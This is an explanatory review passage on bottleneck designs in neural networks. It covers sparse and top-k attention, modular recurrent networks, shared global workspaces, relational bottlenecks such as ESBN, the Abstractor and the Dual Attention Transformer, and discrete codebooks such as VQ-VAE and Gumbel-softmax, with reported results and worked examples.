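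The evidence from language may make the world seem sparser than it is. Speakers leave out what listeners take for granted. For example, someone who says that a dropped ball will hit the ground doesn't add that this assumes nobody catches it. A factor can represent some of these omissions as uncertainty, but an agent that has to handle the exceptions needs more variables.

Goyal and Bengio connect sparsity with global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. In this theory, specialized processes in the brain compete for access to a small shared store, which broadcasts its contents to all of them. If each factor links only a few variables, each step of reasoning has to bring only a few into agreement, so a small store is enough.

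### Top-k and hard attention

Ordinary softmax attention imposes no such limit. Top-k attention applies softmax to the k highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. In the earlier example, the scaled scores for "Mary", "sings" and "she" were 2, 0 and 1. With k = 2, "sings" gets zero weight, the other weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output changes from about (2.9, 0.4) to about (3.2, 0.3). Hard attention selects a single value, either the one with the highest score or one drawn at random according to the weights. This is closer to having one thought at a time, but it is harder to train by gradient descent because a discrete choice does not change smoothly with the scores. Top-k attention is a compromise, since the remaining weights can still change smoothly.

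*A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this idea almost exactly as Bengio described it. The agent represents its surroundings as a set of objects, uses top-k attention to select a few, predicts how those few will change, and merges the result into the full set. Zhao develops the design in a doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and reports that it significantly improves generalization outside the training tasks.

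### Recurrent independent mechanisms

Other designs apply the limit to the parts of the network that do the computing. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that two bouncing balls move independently except when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries one state vector forward, lets every part of that state affect every other part at every step. The paper's model instead divides the state among several modules with separate weights. Each step of its computation has four stages.

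1. Every module sends a query to the current input, which includes an extra "null" element made of zeros.
2. The modules that give the null element the least attention win. In a typical setting, four out of six do.
3. Each winner updates its state with its own weights. The others keep their states unchanged.
4. The winners read from all the modules, including the inactive ones, through ordinary attention.

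In one test, networks had to read a short sequence, wait through blank inputs and then reproduce it. All learned the task with 50 blank steps. With 200, the modular network's error (cross-entropy) was still 0.00, while a transformer's rose to 0.54 and that of LSTMs, a standard kind of recurrent network, rose to between 3.56 and 4.32. The pattern of active modules was different during the blank period, which is some evidence that modules had specialized.

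In another test, networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They trained on 14 × 14 images and had to classify larger ones.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM with the same state size | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
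| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The version with four active modules holds up best by a wide margin. But the version with five does worse than the one with no competition, so the benefit does not grow steadily with sparsity. These results are averages of three runs, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

The modular network also predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM after both had trained on four. Doubling the LSTM's size did not substantially close the gap. Across the Atari video games, replacing an agent's LSTM with the modules greatly improved scores. Without the competition for input, the agent lost much of this gain but still beat the LSTM.

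Almost all of this evidence concerns performance, but *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested specialization directly, using artificial data with a known correct division of labor. Each example came with a rule, such as one particular weighted sum of two inputs, and each modular network had as many modules as there were rules. The paper compared a single large network, modular networks that learned which module to use, and a modular network given the correct assignment.

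The correct assignment helped considerably when there were many rules, but not much when there were few. The networks that had to learn the assignment only slightly outperformed the single network and often specialized poorly. In one example, a module never became active while another handled two rules. These networks blended their modules' outputs with soft weights, so the finding may not carry over fully to top-k competition, but it does show that separate modules need not take on separate jobs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) addresses the problem by activating one block of neurons per layer and adding a training term that balances use across blocks. Balanced use prevents idle modules, but it does not guarantee that the inputs each module receives belong together.

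### A shared workspace

In recurrent independent mechanisms, modules still exchange information in pairs. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these exchanges with a workspace of a few slots, each holding a vector. The modules can be recurrent networks or the token positions of a transformer.

When modules write to the workspace, each slot computes a query from its current contents, and the modules supply keys and values. With top-k attention, only the k best-matching modules can write. A gate then sets how much of the slot's old contents to keep. During the broadcast, every module queries the slots and adds the resulting mixture to its own state. The workspace persists from one layer or time step to the next, so its existing contents affect what it takes in.

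This takes much less computation than comparing all pairs. One of the experiments divides an image into 256 patches and uses eight slots. All-pairs attention needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons per head, while the workspace needs 256 × 8 = 2,048 to write and the same number to read, or 4,096 in total. Doubling the number of patches would quadruple the comparisons for all-pairs attention but double them for the workspace.

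With all-pairs attention, one position can send another a message in a code that no other position uses. A workspace sends every message through the same few slots, which encourages modules to share a code. This is the main reason to expect a workspace to produce more coherent representations. Goyal and Bengio give the example of a fire alarm that has to mean the same thing whether it comes from smell or sight, and they cite evidence that discretizing such messages helps further. However, each module keeps its full private state, and a slot's vector can be as entangled as any other.

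Most of the experiments by Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy or speed of learning. Transformers with a workspace learned faster and did better than ordinary ones at recognizing equilateral triangles and answering questions about colored shapes. The difference was slight on CATER, a set of videos in which a network has to track an object that others may cover. An ordinary transformer found the object 70.8% of the time, one with a workspace and top-k writing 71.1%, and one with a workspace and soft writing 71.3%. CATER was a weak test of the bottleneck because the transformer received each video as only ten positions, which shared eight slots. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model with top-k writing predicted words best among three modular models, but the comparison did not include an ordinary transformer.

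In the more informative of two experiments on the networks' internal states, Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a network that predicts the motion of bouncing balls. They measured how well the network kept different balls in different parts of its state, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for separation no better than chance.

| Communication | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
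|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Separation and accuracy rise and fall together, and both are best at an intermediate width. This is good evidence that limited capacity can organize a representation, at least at the level of whole objects. The choice of width matters a great deal, since two slots did worse than no workspace and ten did little better.

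The other experiment trained networks to draw rows of four digits pixel by pixel. Without a workspace, one module was active for every pixel. When the network had a workspace, different modules handled the middle of the digits, the gaps between them, and the areas above and below. This division of labor is clearer, but the maps of when each module was active cover four test images and don't show what the activations meant. *Associative Transformer* (2023) later built a workspace with 32 slots into vision transformers with up to 12 attention layers.

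### What passes through the workspace

A network can have a workspace and hardly use it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a test that shows what the messages passed through the workspace do. In their small language model, one module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine facts from both modules, which are connected only through the workspace.

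Suppose the model is asked where the football is, in a story where Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a test by He and Wu, the model runs on this story, but the first module's message is replaced with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the answer will be "room". If the message contains the answer and the second module only passes it on, the answer will be "kitchen". If the message names Bill and the second module looks up where Bill is in the original story, the answer will be "hospital".

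The model gave the third kind of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. The message worked by changing what the second module looked up. When He and Wu restored that module's original queries but left the swapped-in message in place, the original answer returned in all but one case. The message therefore acts as a name that another module can use with its own knowledge, much as Bengio had hoped. A version with a slot-based workspace like that of Goyal and colleagues behaved the same way.

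Other workspace models failed the test despite near-perfect accuracy. He and Wu trained two copies of one architecture on different data. One copy combined the message with the second module's knowledge in all 512 cases, while the other copy passed on a finished answer in 511. In another design, a single module could read every fact. Switching off the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and substituting messages from other stories changed none. Performance gains from a workspace are therefore weak evidence that modules share a reusable code, and most of the earlier experiments measured little besides performance.

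The main models have only 6.9 million parameters and cover four people, four objects and four places. He and Wu also tried the swap on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary pretrained transformer, at a point where it produces a name and later looks it up in a table. The expected answer then appeared in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts researchers' reports of a workspace that forms in language models without being built in.

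### Sparse attention in larger models

Two studies from 2025 tested sparse attention in transformers without a shared workspace. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) cites Bengio's idea as a motivation and tests whether attending to only a few positions helps a transformer learn. The researchers compared full attention with top-k attention (k = 5) on eight artificial tasks, such as evaluating nested operations on lists, and kept everything else the same.

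Top-k attention learned faster than full attention on seven of the eight tasks. It reached 95% training accuracy in 121 passes through the data instead of 167 on the list task, and in 6 instead of 53 on the Even Pairs task. Fixed patterns that let each position see only its neighbors gave no consistent benefit, so the benefit comes from choosing positions by their content. The effect on generalization was small. Peak accuracy on new list problems was 36.3% with top-k attention and 35.1% with full attention, and on four tasks every kind of attention stayed near chance. The test examples were of the same kind and length as the training examples, so they did not test new combinations.

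Ram and colleagues' explanation is that keeping only the top scores narrows their range. Softmax is less sensitive to changes in its input scores when they are close together, so training is more stable. This explanation does not involve symbols, and the same effect may account for some of the advantages of earlier top-k designs.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, examined the internals of much larger models. They started from trained language models and gave each connection between two positions a gate that is either open or closed. The gate opens with probability σ(q·k), where q and k are the query and key and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then trained the models further to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original level.

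In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of attention connections stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the much smaller GPT-2, 0.22% stayed open, which is far less than one connection per position on average. Top-k attention cannot be this sparse, even with k = 1, because it gives every position the same number of connections. Draye and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

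This is the strongest evidence at scale that most attention connections are unnecessary and that removing them makes a model easier to trace. However, it concerns which routes information takes, not how that information is represented. An open gate still passes on a full value vector, and the training objective doesn't require a concept to have the same code on every route.

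## Passing on relations and withholding features

A relational bottleneck gives later layers only the results of comparing objects with one another. It withholds the objects' features, which even very sparse attention passes on, so a rule learned from one set of objects should carry over to any other set with the same relations.

### Relations as inner products

In the definition that Webb and colleagues give in their 2023 review, the input is a list of objects, X = (x₁, …, x_N). A relation function r takes two objects and returns one or more numbers that describe how the first relates to the second. The relational signal contains these numbers for every pair and nothing else:

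R = {r(x_i, x_j)} for all i ≠ j

A task is relational if some signal of this form is sufficient for predicting the target. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that restricts a network to such signals or biases it towards them. The network then has far fewer representations to search through, and if the task is relational, at least one of them is sufficient for predicting the target.

The usual relation function is an inner product, which is another name for a dot product:

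r(x_i, x_j) = ⟨φ(x_i), ψ(x_j)⟩

Here φ and ψ are learned encoders that extract the features to compare. If they are the same encoder, the relation is symmetric, like "same color". An asymmetric relation, like "larger than", needs two different encoders. For example, φ could turn the first object into (size, 1) and ψ could turn the second into (1, −size). The inner product is then the first object's size minus the second's, which is positive when the first is larger.

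Webb and colleagues illustrate the goal with pictures that follow the pattern ABA, such as dog-cat-dog and plane-car-plane. Suppose an encoder gives each kind of object a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. The inner product is then 1 for two objects of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Comparing each object with itself and the others gives a 3 × 3 matrix.

| Sequence | Pattern | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
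|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, dog | ABA | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Plane, car, plane | ABA | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Dog, cat, cat | ABB | 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

A classifier that sees only the matrix cannot treat planes differently from dogs. With 100 kinds of object, there are a million possible sequences of three but only five possible matrices, one each for AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. This is why such a network should need so few examples.

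In practice, the matrix can still reveal something about the objects. A cat looks more like a dog than a plane looks like a car, so a real encoder might give 0.6 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. The definition also permits relations that are not really comparisons. If φ returns an object's redness and ψ returns 1 for everything, the "relation" is just the redness of the first object. Webb and colleagues note that inner products with two encoders can approximate any function of a pair, which includes functions that ignore one of the two objects. The design therefore makes comparisons easy to learn but doesn't prevent features from being passed on.

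### Two pathways joined by a memory

In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants who had heard sequences such as "ga ni ga" and "li na li" could recognize the same ABA pattern in new syllables. Neural networks tended to learn the particular syllables instead. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020), Webb, Sinha and Cohen introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), designed to learn such rules from images.

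The ESBN has two pathways. In one, an encoder turns each image into a vector. In the other, an LSTM controller works out the answer but never receives the image vectors. The pathways connect only through a memory, where each row binds an image vector to a vector written by the controller. The controller's vector acts as a role, and the image vector fills it. Each image goes through five steps.

1. The encoder turns the image into a vector z_t.
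2. The controller updates its state, using what it retrieved at the previous step, and writes a role vector k_t.
3. The network takes the dot product of z_t with every stored image vector z_i. Softmax turns these scores into weights w_i, and a separate function turns each score into a confidence c_i between 0 and 1.
4. The network averages the stored role vectors and their confidences, using the weights w_i, and multiplies the result by a learned gate. The controller receives this at the next step.
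5. The memory stores the new pair, k_t and z_t.

When the images are dog, cat, dog, the cat matches the first dog poorly, so the controller retrieves the first role with low confidence. The second dog matches the first well, so the confidence is high. The controller would receive almost the same inputs for plane, car, plane.

The ESBN uses the confidence value because softmax only compares scores with one another. If the memory contains a single image, softmax gives it a weight of 1 however bad the match is. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, the ESBN did worse on tasks that depend on whether two images match, but not on tasks where finding the best match is enough.

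They tested the network on images of 100 characters. In the hardest versions, they withheld 95 or 98 characters from training and built every test problem from the withheld ones. The table gives averages over ten trained networks of each kind.

| Task | Characters in training | Training problems | ESBN | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two characters are the same | 2 | 4 | 100.0% | 72.3% | 50% |
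| Find the pair with the same relation as a sample pair | 5 | 480 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 50% |
| Find which of three characters is missing from a row | 5 | 360 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 25% |
| Complete an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern | 5 | 8,640 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 25% |

The transformer completed 98.3% of the patterns when no characters were withheld, so it could learn the rule. But when it was trained on only five characters, it could not apply the rule reliably to new ones. The ESBN also reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 updates, while the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands.

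In *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) compared the ESBN with a Neural Turing Machine, which also looks up its memory by content but stores everything in one undivided table. The Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better than a plain LSTM on new objects, so memory alone does not explain the ESBN's success. Sinha and colleagues credit the separation of its two pathways.

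However, the ESBN's performance is partly due to a preprocessing step called temporal context normalization, which rescales each entry of the image vectors according to its mean and spread over the images in the same problem. Without it, the ESBN stayed at chance on the same/different task even when it had trained on all the characters, and its score on the missing-character task with 95 characters withheld fell from 99.7% to 62.0%. Webb and colleagues did little tuning of the networks without normalization, so longer training or other settings might have improved some of them.

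Normalization already compares the images in a problem. When there are only two, any entry on which they agree becomes zero for both, and any entry on which they differ becomes a pair of equal and opposite values. Apart from any learned rescaling, two matching images therefore become the same vector of zeros, whatever character they show. This makes it less surprising that four training problems were enough. But the other networks received the same normalized vectors, and none scored above 72.3%.

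The ESBN's codes are closer to symbols than those of most networks. Webb and colleagues found that the role vectors the network wrote for training characters overlapped heavily with those for new characters. Unlike the unit John-agent, the ESBN's roles are not tied to one filler, although they are continuous vectors rather than discrete codes.

The ESBN does not need orderly image vectors. Webb and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random projection, which mixes the pixels arbitrarily, and the ESBN generalized about as well as before. The transformer did significantly worse. The bottleneck therefore gives the network coherent codes for roles without requiring coherent codes for the objects that fill them.

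### From a similarity matrix to symbols in attention

Giancarlo Kerg and colleagues simplified the design in 2022. Their Compositional Relation Network (CoRelNet) has no memory or controller. It computes the similarity matrix for all the objects at once and passes it to an MLP as the only input. This closely follows the dog-and-cat example. Because an MLP has a fixed number of inputs, CoRelNet works only for a fixed number of objects. It also uses a single number for each pair of objects, so it cannot represent "same color" and "same shape" separately.

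Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors*, turned the idea into a component for transformers. Leaving out the scaling by √d_k, ordinary self-attention and their version, relational cross-attention, differ in one term:

Self-attention: softmax(QKᵀ) V

Relational cross-attention: softmax(QKᵀ) S

The queries and keys still come from the objects, but a table S of learned vectors, called symbols, replaces the values. Each position has one symbol, which stays the same for every input after training. This change would have made the output at "she" identical for "Mary" and "Anna".

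In an invented example, let the three symbols be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The score is 4 for two objects of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

| Position | Output for dog, cat, dog | Output for plane, car, plane | Output for dog, cat, cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.01, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.01, 0.50) | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) |
| 2 | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | (0.01, 0.50, 0.50) |
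| 3 | (0.50, 0.01, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.01, 0.50) | (0.01, 0.50, 0.50) |

The output at position 1 means "the same kind as the third object". With ordinary attention and the same weights, it would have been 99% dog in one case and 99% plane in the other.

An Abstractor layer also lets the symbols attend to one another and passes each through a small network. Several attention heads can compare the objects on different features, which removes one of CoRelNet's limits. A second Abstractor can take the first one's outputs as its objects and compare relations with each other, for example to check whether two rows of shapes follow the same pattern. Softmax still discards the absolute strength of a match, as it did in the ESBN, so some versions replace it with a function that acts on each score separately.

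Altabaa and colleagues tested the design on sorting. They generated 64 random objects, each a list of eight numbers, and put them in an arbitrary order. The network received ten of the objects, shuffled, and had to output their positions in sorted order. An answer counted only if all ten positions were right. With 1,000 to 1,500 training sequences, the Abstractor sorted every test sequence correctly, while a standard transformer sorted none correctly.

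The Abstractor model had extra layers, which might have helped by themselves. In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues report that a control with the same extra layers but ordinary cross-attention learned much more slowly than the Abstractor. This is good evidence that the Abstractor learned faster because it withheld the features.

However, the sorting task measures how fast a network learns, not how well it handles new objects. The test sequences contain the same 64 objects as the training sequences, and because the order is arbitrary, no network could predict where a new object belongs. To test transfer, Altabaa and colleagues trained an Abstractor on a different set of 64 objects, froze its relational part, and trained the rest of the network on the original task. This only slightly reduced the number of examples needed. One might expect a relational part that was independent of its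 objects to help more, although the new network still had to learn the order of its own 64 objects.

### Restoring the features

Altabaa and colleagues call sorting a fully relational task, because only the order of the objects matters. Many tasks are partly relational. For example, to name the color of the odd one out in a row of shapes, a network has to compare the shapes and then report a feature of one of them. For such tasks, they let the output layers attend to the objects' ordinary vectors as well as to the Abstractor's symbols.

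Language depends on features throughout. The word that follows "Mary sings" depends on what "sings" means, not just on how it relates to "Mary". Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, argue that designs such as CoRelNet and the Abstractor are too restrictive for this kind of work because they take something away from the network. Their Dual Attention Transformer adds something instead. In each layer, some attention heads are ordinary and others are relational, and the layer joins their outputs together. The output of a relational head at position i is

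Σ_j α_ij ( r(x_i, x_j) W_r + s_j W_s )

The weights α_ij are ordinary attention weights. The relation vector r(x_i, x_j) replaces the usual value vector. Its channel ℓ contains the inner product ⟨x_i A_ℓ, x_j B_ℓ⟩, where the learned matrices A_ℓ and B_ℓ pick out the features to compare. The symbol s_j identifies the object at the other end of the relation. The learned matrices W_r and W_s give the relation vector and the symbol the same width so that they can be added.

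The Dual Attention Transformer differs from the Abstractor mainly in that it chooses an object and compares it in separate operations. In the Abstractor, the attention weight is the relation. A head in the Dual Attention Transformer could use grammar to find the noun that "she" refers to, then pass on how similar the two words are in meaning.

The symbol can stand for the object's position, its distance from the receiving token, or a rough category. For language models, Altabaa and Lafferty use categories. The network compares each token with a learned list of 1,024 templates, or 2,048 in the largest model, and uses softmax to blend the matching symbols. They argue that a finite list keeps the token's full features out, but a blend of so many vectors can carry a good deal of graded information about the token.

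In the Dual Attention Transformer, features can also bypass the relational heads through the ordinary heads and the residual stream. The network can use relations but doesn't have to depend on them, so the architecture isn't a bottleneck in the strict sense.

Altabaa and Lafferty first tested it on grids of simple shapes, where the network must determine whether a given relation holds. It needed fewer examples than a standard transformer, especially for deciding whether two rows follow the same pattern. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than the mixed one. CoRelNet did slightly better still, which is some evidence that a strict bottleneck helps when the task is purely relational.

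The gains on other tasks varied. In image recognition, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.7% on the CIFAR-10 dataset and from 68.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-100, with fewer weights. On mathematical problems, a two-layer version got 77.8% of characters right when expanding products of polynomials, compared with 74.1% for a slightly larger transformer. At predicting the next term in a sequence, the two scored 91.6% and 91.4%.

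### Does the advantage transfer to language?

Altabaa and Lafferty trained language models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Approximate size | Standard transformer | Dual Attention Transformer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
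| 750 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The Dual Attention models were 2% to 3% smaller, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. But the gain shrinks as the models grow, even though the largest models had the fewest training tokens per parameter, and a design that learns from little data might help most in that setting. Even the largest model is small by current standards, and these results give little reason to expect a large benefit at the size of today's leading models.

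Perplexity also doesn't show what improved. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) looked at this more closely in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, an entry for the BabyLM challenge. Researchers in the challenge train language models on 10 million or 100 million words of the kind of text children might encounter. Most of the paper's controlled comparisons used 10 million words and models with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

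The main test was BLiMP, which pairs each grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The best Dual Attention configuration scored 70.66% and the best standard transformer 68.16%, each averaged over three runs. The gains were largest for rules about sentence structure, such as subject-verb agreement, the use of quantifiers like "every", and the restrictions that rule out questions like "What did you meet the man who bought?" They were smaller for rules that depend on particular words or meanings. One would expect this pattern if relational heads help with structure.

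The two kinds of model also differed in their initial weights, the symbols available to them and, in the best configurations, the activation function. The activation function is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Dual Attention models that used GELU, as the standard transformers did, were still ahead by 2.3 points in one setting and 1.7 in another. The other differences leave some doubt about how much of the gain is due to relational attention itself.

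Brasoveanu and colleagues then varied how many of the 12 heads were relational. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Relational heads | BLiMP score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.67% |
| 3 | 69.70% |
| 4 | 69.18% |
| 6 | 70.33% |
| 8 | 69.23% |
| 9 | 68.22% |
| 11 | 68.22% |

An even split scored highest, but scores generally fell as the share of relational heads grew. They conclude that the benefit comes from having some relational heads rather than many. Because the total number of heads is fixed, each added relational head replaces an ordinary one, so the decline may reflect the loss of word features.

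A model with just one relational head in twelve achieved most of the improvement over the comparable standard transformer, which scored 67.76%. Perhaps a language model needs only a little explicitly relational information. But the unmatched differences between the models could also explain why such a small change was accompanied by most of the gain.

Another possibility is that the relational heads help by carrying information about position. In the head-count experiment they passed on only symbols, as in the Abstractor, and each symbol stood for the distance between two tokens. But information about distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate comparison with five runs per condition, symbols chosen by a token's content scored 68.90%, not significantly different from the 69.34% for distance symbols.

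The two studies also got different results with symbol-only heads. In a small experiment on children's stories, Altabaa and Lafferty found that a Dual Attention model with these heads did no better than a standard transformer. Brasoveanu and colleagues found that symbol-only heads did as well as heads with full relation vectors at 10 million words. At 100 million words, full relation vectors did better on six of seven benchmarks, scoring 79.30% against 78.44% on BLiMP. That result compares only one run of each kind, and in another pair of runs the model with full relation vectors failed to train properly.

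Their best entry ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track. This shows that a competitive small model can include relational heads, but the entry also used a different training objective, optimizer and curriculum, so the ranking doesn't show that the heads made it competitive.

### Can people read the relation channels?

A relation channel should be easier to interpret than an ordinary value vector, because it is a single number about a known pair of tokens. For any word, one can list the other words that a channel scores highly with it. Altabaa and Lafferty did this for their 343-million-parameter language model. In one first-layer channel, "model" scored highly with "state", "machine" and "mathematical". In one twelfth-layer channel, "state" scored highly with "mathematical", "model" and "computation". They report that the channels tend to link words with related meanings, whereas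 ordinary attention weights more often follow position, grammar and punctuation.

These two examples come from a model with 1,536 channels, 64 in each of 24 layers. Both link words from one subject area, which is a much vaguer relation than "is the subject of" or "is larger than". Each score is also a sum of products over several features, so a channel can be polysemantic, with high scores for different reasons on different pairs. Altabaa and Lafferty did not change a channel's value to see whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. He and Wu did this kind of test when they swapped messages. Without one, it is unclear whether the model uses these channels in the way their high-scoring words suggest.

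## Replacing continuous vectors with discrete symbols

Almost all the vectors in the designs described so far are continuous, including the scores in a relation channel. A discrete bottleneck replaces a vector with an entry from a finite list, so two inputs get either exactly the same code or different ones. A code doesn't automatically have a single meaning, though, and codes can't fill different roles unless the network has some way to combine them.

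### Vector quantization

Engineers first used vector quantization to compress data. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built it into an autoencoder, the VQ-VAE. The network learns a codebook of K vectors, e₁ to e_K. The encoder turns an input into a vector z_e, and the network looks up the nearest code:

k = argmin_j ‖z_e − e_j‖

The decoder then receives e_k instead of z_e. The table shows this step for the output at "she" in the earlier attention example, using an invented codebook of three codes.

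| Attention output | Squared distance to (3, 0) | To (0, 3) | To (2, 2) | Code passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary", full attention: (2.9, 0.4) | 0.17 | 15.17 | 3.37 | (3, 0) |
| "Mary", top-2 attention: (3.2, 0.3) | 0.13 | 17.53 | 4.33 | (3, 0) |
| "Anna", full attention: (0.2, 3.1) | 17.45 | 0.05 | 4.45 | (0, 3) |

Quantization removes the small difference between the two outputs for Mary but, unlike a relational bottleneck, keeps Mary and Anna apart.

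As with hard attention, the discrete choice makes training difficult, because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The VQ-VAE therefore uses a straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. The full training objective is:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z_e] − e_k‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e_k]‖²

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant, so the middle term, the codebook loss, moves only the code towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, moves only the encoder's output towards the code. Instead of using the codebook loss, one can set each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it (*Generative Models*, 2026). Van den Oord and colleagues used β = 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made no difference.

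In one training step for the first row of the table, with a step size of 0.1, the gradient at the decoder's input might be (0.5, −1). The straight-through estimator copies this gradient to the encoder's output, and the commitment loss adds (−0.05, 0.2). Together they move the output from (2.9, 0.4) to about (2.86, 0.48). The codebook loss moves the code from (3, 0) to (2.98, 0.08). The other two codes do not change. After enough steps like this, the output may be closer to (2, 2), and the network will then use that code instead.

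When van den Oord and colleagues compressed photographs into grids of codes that took up about 1/43 as many bits, the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. In a VQ-VAE trained on speech, the codes preserved the words but not the intonation, and changing the speaker label produced the same words in another voice. The codes seem to be independent of sensory detail, although the decoder received the speaker's identity separately, so there was little need for the codes to include it.

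*Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the straight-through gradient is biased but effective in practice. It can fail when a small change in the code has a large effect. The memory in *Lngram* (2026) uses strings of bits as addresses in a table, where flipping one bit retrieves a different entry. Training with the straight-through gradient did not converge, so the model instead compares the entries that several alternative codes would have retrieved.

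### Gumbel-softmax

Another approach is to draw a symbol at random from a list of probabilities, in a way that gradients can pass through. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced the standard version. As *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets it out, the network draws a number u_j between 0 and 1 for each symbol and turns it into noise, g_j = −log(−log u_j). Adding this noise to the log-probabilities log π_j and taking the largest total selects each symbol with exactly its own probability. Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the largest" with a softmax:

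x = softmax((log π + g) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single choice. Suppose three symbols have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the uniform random draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. Each draw u is converted to Gumbel noise, −log(−log u), and added to the log of the symbol's probability. The totals are −0.70, 0.30 and −1.94, so the second symbol is chosen this time.

| Temperature | Weights on the three symbols |
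|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.68, 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 |

At high temperatures, the gradient is smooth but the network passes on a blend of symbols. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single symbol but makes the gradients erratic. A common compromise is to pass on only the symbol with the largest weight and compute the gradient from the soft weights.

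A weighted blend of codes is a weak bottleneck because the weights can carry continuous information. When van den Oord and colleagues tried training with soft quantization that gradually hardened, the decoder always learned to undo the blending, and no real quantization took place.

### Why codebooks collapse

A network with hundreds of codes may end up using only a few, a failure known as codebook collapse. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes it as a longstanding problem that can be especially severe in large codebooks. The training step above shows one cause, since it moved only the chosen code. As the encoder's outputs shift during training, a code that no output selects stays where it is and becomes even less likely to be selected later.

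In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) deal with this by updating the unselected codes, as well as the selected ones, to follow the encoder's drift. On a dataset of faces, nearly all the codes stayed in use. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) tests a simpler remedy, which resets codes rarely used in the last ten batches to an average of recent encoder outputs. This improved reconstruction.

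Counting the codes in use can miss a collapse. Suppose a network uses one of its four codes for 97% of inputs and each of the others for 1%. All four are in use, but the perplexity, which here measures the effective number of equally common codes, is only 1.2. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) therefore evaluates a codebook by both the share of codes in use and how evenly they are used.

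### Codebooks inside a transformer

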